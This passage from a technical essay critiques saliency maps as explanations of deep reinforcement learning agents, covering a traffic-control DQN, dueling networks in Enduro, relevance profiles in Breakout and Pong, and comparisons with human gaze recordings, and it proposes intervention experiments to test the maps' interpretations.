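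*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) trains a DQN to steer one simulated aircraft across a square 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in the middle. The network receives six numbers instead of an image: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. At each step the program differentiates the largest Q with respect to these numbers and displays the derivatives as bars.

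On a sample flight, the bars for the restricted zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone. The bar for the target's distance rose later. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret the peak as heightened awareness of the zone and the later rise as a shift of focus to the goal, but they report no experiment to test either interpretation.

The first reading has a problem because the zone's centre is always at (20, 20), so two of the six inputs never changed during training. A constant input does the same job as the constant term that every neuron already has, and the network had no examples from which to learn what a different zone position would mean. A large derivative with respect to these inputs may only indicate that Q is changing steeply in that part of the flight, for whatever reason.

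An experimenter could test this by moving the zone five miles to one side, changing the two inputs to match, and checking whether the aircraft avoids the new area. If it still flew the old route, the bars could not have represented awareness of the zone's location.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

One reply to these failures is that a saliency map can be useful without explaining anything. Atrey and colleagues recommend maps as an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can test. Their Amidar experiment supports this use. The maps highlighted the displayed score, an unlikely thing to suspect of influencing the agent, and the manipulations then showed that it affected play. Annasamy and Sycara's extra-pellet test also began with a map.

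Exploratory use of saliency maps can miss harmful shortcuts, because a map is most likely to lead to an experiment when it looks odd, and a harmful shortcut can look reasonable. In Pong, the maps marked the opponent's paddle, but this already made sense to viewers. The maps therefore did not prompt anyone to test it, and it was the decision tree that exposed the shortcut.

An experimenter who tests only bright regions will also miss any cue that the map leaves dark. Saturation can leave a car dark even though the network has fully detected it, and a blur-based map can miss a ball whose position the agent remembers. Testing some objects that the map leaves dark in each experiment would show how often this happens.

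Recorded play can sometimes give reason to reject a hypothesis before anyone alters the game. Atrey and colleagues point out that a cause nearly always produces a statistical association, so finding none in recorded play is strong evidence against a causal claim. For Enduro, a program could record the distance to the nearest car in the player's path and the brightness of the centred advantage map around that car over whole races. If the two were unrelated, that would count strongly against the claim about collisions. A relation would justify the more laborious experiment of altering the game.

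### A test for Enduro

"The value stream watches the road" does not yet fit the standard form, because it names no behaviour, and V has no direct effect on how a dueling agent drives. The last slot therefore has to contain something else that an experimenter can measure. One version would be:

{road} is salient ⟹ the value stream has learned {the course of the road}, resulting in {a V that changes with the road as the expected return does}

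The experimenter would save the game at several hundred moments drawn at random from whole races, make one change at each, and record V and the nine centred advantages before and after. The network takes four frames as input at once, so the change has to appear in all of them. Shifting a car sideways in only the newest frame would give the network a false signal of movement.

| Change | Kept the same | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
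|---|---|---|---|
| Bend a straight, empty road | Panel, weather and player's lane | V moves in the same direction as the return | V hardly moves although the return does |
| Move the car ahead into the next lane | Road, panel and the car's distance | V moves less than it does for a bend | V moves as much as for a bend, or more |
| Add a car at the horizon | Road, panel and nearby traffic | V moves less than it does for a bend | V responds to the car but not to a bend |
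| Change the cars left to pass from 150 to 15 | Road and traffic | V moves less than it does for a bend | V depends mainly on the panel |
| Hide the road's edges | Cars and panel | V no longer distinguishes bends from straights | V still distinguishes them |
| Shift the mountains | Road, traffic and panel | V hardly moves | V moves as much as for a bend |

The bend has to be tested on an empty road because the game draws cars along the road. In traffic, bending the road would also move every car, making this a fat-hand change. Hiding the edges tests whether the cars alone are enough to reveal a bend. If V still distinguishes bends from straights in traffic, the network may be inferring the bend from the line of cars, much as the Pong agents inferred the ball from a paddle. This result should count for less than the others because the game never draws a road without edges in clear weather.

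To measure how the real return changes, the experimenter continues the game from each saved moment. Because the published network's V is an average over all nine actions, the matching return is the average over nine continuations, each starting with a different action and then following the agent's usual policy. Without this comparison, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a large change in V was just a reaction to an unusual screen.

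Testing the claim about the advantage stream requires the same changes to the game but different measurements. Moving the car ahead into the next lane should change the centred advantages of steering and braking much more than adding a car at the horizon does. If the stream responds "only" to cars immediately in front, as stated in the 2016 caption, bending an empty road should not change the centred advantages. That would be surprising, because the agent has to steer around bends.

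The two-pixel road illustrates how a network could produce the published pattern of maps and still fail this test. Removing the nearby car changes V by 2.7 but the centred advantage of steering by only 0.8, so the value output responds more strongly to the car than the advantage output does.

The experimenter should repeat the test on several dueling networks, since one network may respond in ways that others don't. They should also test a plain DQN, using the average of its Q-values in place of V. If the DQN responded in the same way, the results would show what matters in Enduro, but not that the two streams play a special role.

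Blüml and colleagues list no Enduro variations, so anyone changing the game would first have to find the relevant memory cells. Another option is to use the rebuilt Enduro in JAXtari, but the agents would then need to train in it, because small differences in how it draws the screen could affect a network trained on the original.

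## Measuring saliency over training and against human gaze

Researchers can improve on inspecting a few frames even if they don't change Enduro's game state, which takes a lot of preparation. Some have labelled the objects on the screen, added up the saliency on each one over many frames, and repeated this as the agent learned. Others have compared saliency maps with recordings of where human players look. The measurements over training come from other games, but the gaze recordings include Enduro.

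### Relevance on a ball, a paddle and a tunnel

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, followed the relevance maps of a DQN while it learned Breakout. They saved a copy of the network after each of 200 training epochs and repeated the training six times. Then they took 1,000 frames from one fully trained network's game and ran every saved copy on them. An early copy could therefore respond to a tunnel through the bricks that it could never have dug itself. For each object, they measured relevance in proportion to size:

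r = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

An object that covers 1% of the screen and receives 10% of the relevance has r = 10. A patch of average relevance has r = 1.

The ball became relevant first and the paddle a few epochs later, before the networks could play well. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off around epoch 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpreted this as a shift to a tunnel-building strategy. In a network with only one fully connected layer, the ball and paddle became relevant very early, but the tunnel never did. That network also missed the ball about one time in four.

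The result for the tunnel depends on the kind of map. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the measurement with gradients, the tunnel received no saliency in any of the six networks, and the area around the ball received more than the ball itself. In their relevance maps, the rule for the first layer ignores brightness and spreads each neuron's relevance over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so some of the black tunnel's relevance may come from neighbouring bricks.

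They also measured how much the choice of action mattered to the network:

Δq = (largest Q − smallest Q) / largest Q

After two epochs, Δq fluctuated with no clear pattern. After 200 epochs, it was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the paddle had to act. Although the network was a plain DQN with no advantage stream, it had learned when its choice matters, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the advantage stream in Enduro.

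### Object profiles for four algorithms

Beylier and colleagues, in a paper of November 2025 that they have since revised, turned the idea into a general procedure. They call the result an attention profile, although it measures saliency on labelled objects. A program computes it in four steps:

1. It runs the network on a frame and uses relevance propagation to find how much each of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer contributes to the output.
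2. It keeps the smallest group of neurons that together account for at least 90% of this relevance.
3. For each neuron in the group, it sends a relevance of 1 back to the pixels and adds up the amount that reaches each object.
4. It multiplies that amount by the neuron's own relevance, adds the products for all the neurons in the group, and averages over the frames.

In symbols, the value for object *o* is

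h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Pₖ(o, x)

Here N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron *k* on frame *x*, and Pₖ(o, x) is the amount that reaches the object's pixels from that neuron. Suppose the group has two neurons, with relevances of 6 and 3. The first sends 50% of its relevance to the ball and 10% to the paddle, and the second sends 10% to the ball and 60% to the paddle. The ball's value is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 3.3, and the paddle's is 6 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.4. The profile leaves out the rest, which lands on the background, so the ball has 58% of the saliency on objects.

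Beylier and colleagues used the same 50 frames of a game for every agent and every stage of training. The frames came from ten untrained and ten trained agents, and each frame had to show all the labelled objects without overlap. The program read the positions of moving objects from the console's memory. Varying the number of frames between 5 and 200 changed the values but not the overall pattern.

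They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A2C and PPO train an actor and a critic. The other two algorithms are DQN and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. All four used the same image layers and hidden layer.

In Breakout, saliency moved early in training from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle for every algorithm, before the agents' scores rose noticeably. The algorithms later diverged, as the approximate final figures show.

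| Algorithm | Final score | Share of saliency on the bricks | Effect of recolouring the bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 400 | 20% | Little or none |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | Little or none |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | Almost complete failure |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | Almost complete failure |

The final profiles separated the algorithms in all four games. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the results ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the smallest possible with 99 random shuffles. Agents with the same image layers and similar scores can therefore differ consistently in what their maps highlight. Comparisons between Wang and colleagues' dueling network and the actor-critic agents that others examined in Enduro call for caution, since the training algorithm alone could make their maps differ.

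### From profiles to behaviour

For the last column of the table, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks during play and compared the reward with that of the normal game. The networks receive grey images, so the change affected only brightness. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. The control change did not lower any algorithm's reward. QR-DQN is the most informative case because it scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, and only its profile was a sign of the weakness.

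The recolouring shows that DQN and QR-DQN depended on the brightness of the bricks, but it does not show what they used it for. The networks may have tracked gaps in the wall, or the new brightness may have disturbed their detection of the ball. A2C and PPO were robust to the recolouring, but they may still have used the bricks, because they could have responded to the wall's shape at any brightness.

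Beylier and colleagues suspected the replay buffer, the store of past experiences that DQN and QR-DQN reuse and the other two algorithms lack. They varied its size from 100 to a million experiences, with three agents for each setting. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, but the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Varying the buffer size gives stronger evidence than comparing four algorithms that differ in many ways. Still, a larger buffer could make an agent fragile and shift its saliency for separate reasons.

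Beylier and colleagues used a custom version of Pong to test how rewards affect saliency. One variant had a second ball that earned nothing. In another, the agent gained a point for returning the second ball and lost one for missing it. Agents in the first variant had more saliency on the original ball, and agents in the other had more on the second ball. The researchers then gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly chose the ball with the larger share of saliency. Swapping the balls' colours and retraining did not change the pattern of saliency.

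The unrewarded ball kept some saliency, and the agents sometimes chose it. Beylier and colleagues describe this as attention to an irrelevant cue. However, the white and yellow balls differ by only about 10 of 255 brightness levels after conversion to grey. An agent needs information about both balls to tell them apart, so some saliency on the unrewarded one is expected. The agents could sometimes choose it because they mistake it for the rewarded ball.

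The last case used a simulated arm with 26 muscles, controlled by PPO agents that received images and signals about the body's position and movement. One task was to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour of a screen. When the buttons stayed in place, the agents relied mainly on the body signals. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres had more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009). But they performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 against 76.4, so the comparison is between agents that had mastered their task and agents that mostly had not. When saliency was measured with gradients instead of relevance, the difference was in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

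### Objections that the profiles meet

Using the same frames throughout training partly answers the objection that saliency maps merely detect edges. The edges in a fixed frame do not change, so any change in the saliency profile must come from the network's weights. However, the level of saliency at any one time can still reflect the picture. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball's share of saliency was larger even before training began. Comparisons between agents and over time are therefore more reliable than statements such as "60% of its attention is on the bricks".

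That figure also depends on an object's area, because the profile sums the saliency of all the object's pixels, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues divided by the number of pixels. Suppose the bricks cover 800 pixels and have 60% of the saliency, while a ball of 4 pixels has 20%. The bricks have three times the ball's total saliency, but the ball has about 67 times as much per pixel.

A program picks the frames for the profiles, so nobody can select the ones that best fit an interpretation. Measuring at several points in training does not by itself prevent such selection. For example, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares maps from successive stages of training for a DQN and a curiosity-driven agent, and describes the curiosity-driven agent's maps as increasingly focused. But it compares the maps by eye, and it presents these two agents because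 their maps contrast so clearly.

Beylier and colleagues also link their interpretations to behaviour, which few earlier studies of saliency had done. They repeated the main measurements with gradients, smoothed gradients and blurring. The methods showed similar changes in saliency over training and greater saliency on bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, but the exact shares of saliency differed. In the custom Pong game, the three other methods put more saliency on the agent's displayed score. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency may have spilled over from the nearby paddle, though the networks may also have been sensitive to the score.

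People still have to choose the objects. A profile cannot show whether an agent relies on something that nobody labelled, and it cannot represent distances or speeds. In Enduro, someone would have to decide where "near" cars end and "distant" cars begin, and whether the horizon is an object. The rule that every object must be visible would also exclude all frames of an empty road, which are needed for comparison under the 2016 interpretation.

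The profiles also do not separate value from action, because Beylier and colleagues computed them from a hidden layer that the actor and critic share. A dueling network would suit the question better because its two streams have separate hidden layers. An experimenter could calculate one profile from V and another from the centred advantage over several hundred frames of Enduro, half of them without traffic. This would replace Wang and colleagues' two pairs of pictures with numbers that researchers could check against other networks.

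### Where people look in Enduro

The main source of human gaze data for these games is *Atari-HEAD*, a public dataset by Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019). Four amateur players spent 117 hours on 20 games, including Enduro, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. The game waited for a key press at every frame and ran at no more than 20 frames a second, a third of its normal speed, so the players had time to look around before acting. In Enduro, they averaged 336 points in 15 minutes, which puts them early on the second day of the race. This score does not mean that they drove badly, because 15 minutes at the slower speed correspond to at most five minutes of normal play.

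Zhang and colleagues trained a network on each game's recordings to predict where people look. Enduro was the most predictable of the 20 games, with an AUC of 0.988. The AUC is the probability that the prediction ranks a pixel people looked at above one they did not, so chance is 0.5. A standard model of visual contrast reached only 0.465, and a measure of movement reached 0.728. A saliency map that marked only high-contrast spots would therefore not resemble human gaze in this game. However, gaze in Enduro might be so predictable because players' eyes rarely leave a small part of the screen.

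In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) built an attention module into PPO agents and measured how well its maps matched these recordings of human gaze in five games, including Enduro. They also tested two earlier designs, including Yang and colleagues' module with its "gazes".

The table gives two of their measures for Enduro. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the average brightness of the map where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean. The shuffled AUC is stricter because it compares the pixels people looked at in this frame with pixels they looked at in other frames. A map that always marks the region people look at most can have a high NSS, but its shuffled AUC will be about 0.5.

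| Attention module | NSS | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attention network (DAQN) | 0.586 | 0.527 |
| Yang and colleagues' module, trained with PPO | 0.922 | 0.552 |
| Nikulin and colleagues, coarse maps | 1.588 | 0.530 |
| The same, with spatial information pooled | 0.251 | 0.536 |
| Nikulin and colleagues, fine maps | 0.629 | 0.579 |

The agent with coarse maps drove very well, averaging 5,094 points, and had the highest NSS, but its shuffled AUC was barely above chance. Its map was bright where people generally look on the screen but hardly followed their gaze from moment to moment. Coarseness may explain some of this, since each cell covers a large patch of the screen. The fine maps did slightly better, though their results varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation 0.107). Averages over all frames can therefore suggest a resemblance to human gaze that is mostly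 absent from individual frames.

No design was best in every game, and Nikulin and colleagues did not name an overall best. Their maps, like Yang and colleagues' gazes, do not distinguish value from action, so the Enduro figures neither support nor contradict Wang and colleagues' interpretation of the two streams.

### Agents' maps and gaze during training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, asked whether agents' saliency maps become more like human gaze as the agents learn. They trained PPO agents on six games, none of them Enduro, and made blur-based maps of the action output for 100 frames of each game. Agents reach situations that do not appear in the human recordings, so the researchers compared the maps with a network's prediction of where a person would look.

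The average correlation between the maps and the predicted gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after, so about half of the final correlation was present before the agents had learned anything. The maps' similarity to gaze also rose and fell with the agents' scores; the average correlation between the two was 0.813 across ten stages of training.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because anything that increases during training will correlate with the score. Similarity to a simple map of movement correlated with the score almost as strongly in three of the five games where agents scored at all. In Breakout, for example, the correlation was 0.641, compared with 0.664 for human gaze. In Frostbite and Seaquest, similarity to the movement map did not predict the score, but similarity to human gaze did. Guo and colleagues also compared finished agents trained with other algorithms,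 where a shared trend over time is not an issue, and found an average correlation of 0.631 between similarity to gaze and score.

Agents that differed only in their random starting point had very similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.924. This makes it less likely that maps from a single network, such as the Enduro maps, are due to chance. But the wide blur hides small differences, and maps that are similar overall can still differ on a single car.

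Another of their experiments varied the discount factor. The maps were most like human gaze at γ = 0.9, which gives later rewards much less weight than the usual 0.99. At 0.99, the Seaquest agents' maps also highlighted the oxygen bar. At 0.9999, the Breakout agents' maps mainly highlighted the number of lives left. People rarely look at such displays because they can remember the information.

These are maps of the action output, but one would expect the displays to affect mainly value. The displays may appear in the maps because the blur formula also counts changes common to all the action scores.

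Guo and colleagues also used gaze to diagnose mistakes. For each game except Freeway, they examined 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. In the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze than usual, and they concluded that the agents had missed something important. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual, which suggested that the agents had detected the danger but responded badly. This diagnosis assumes that human gaze marks what the agent needed to see, and that a bright enemy on the map means the agent has identified it as an enemy. Blurring part of the frame cannot show the latter.

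### What a resemblance to gaze can mean

Gaze is an incomplete record of the visual information people use. People see sharply only at the centre of their field of view, so they move their eyes to collect detail, but they also notice things to the side and remember what they saw earlier. They can also look at something that does not help them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person playing Freeway at normal speed is looking at a red car 205 milliseconds before a pink one hits the chicken.

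Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tried to infer from people's actions which features of the screen they use. They used the human recordings and play by DQN-type agents in six games, including Enduro. For each, they trained one network to mask most of the screen's features and another to predict the player's next action from what remained. The maps for people were sparser than those for agents and closer to a model of recent human gaze.

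This method can capture things a player sees without looking at them directly, but its evidence is correlational. A feature can predict an action because it accompanies the real cause, as the opponent's paddle accompanies the ball in Pong. Krauss and Yairi also removed score displays from the images, so their Enduro maps cannot show whether people or agents use the number of cars left to pass.

An agent's overall gaze can closely match a human's even when its behaviour differs. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that sees only one of 25 parts of the screen at a time and has to choose where to look next. Early in a game, its overall gaze map resembled the human one, but it looked at things in a different order. In one scene from Asterix, it kept looking at an empty area while its own character was in the opposite corner. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that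 saliency maps alone are not enough to evaluate how an agent samples the screen.

A person playing Enduro can glance at the panel once and remember roughly how many cars are left to pass. If a dueling network's V depends on that number, the network has to get it from every input. A faithful value map would then mark the panel constantly while the person watched the traffic, so a map that wrongly marked the nearest car would match human gaze better than the faithful one.
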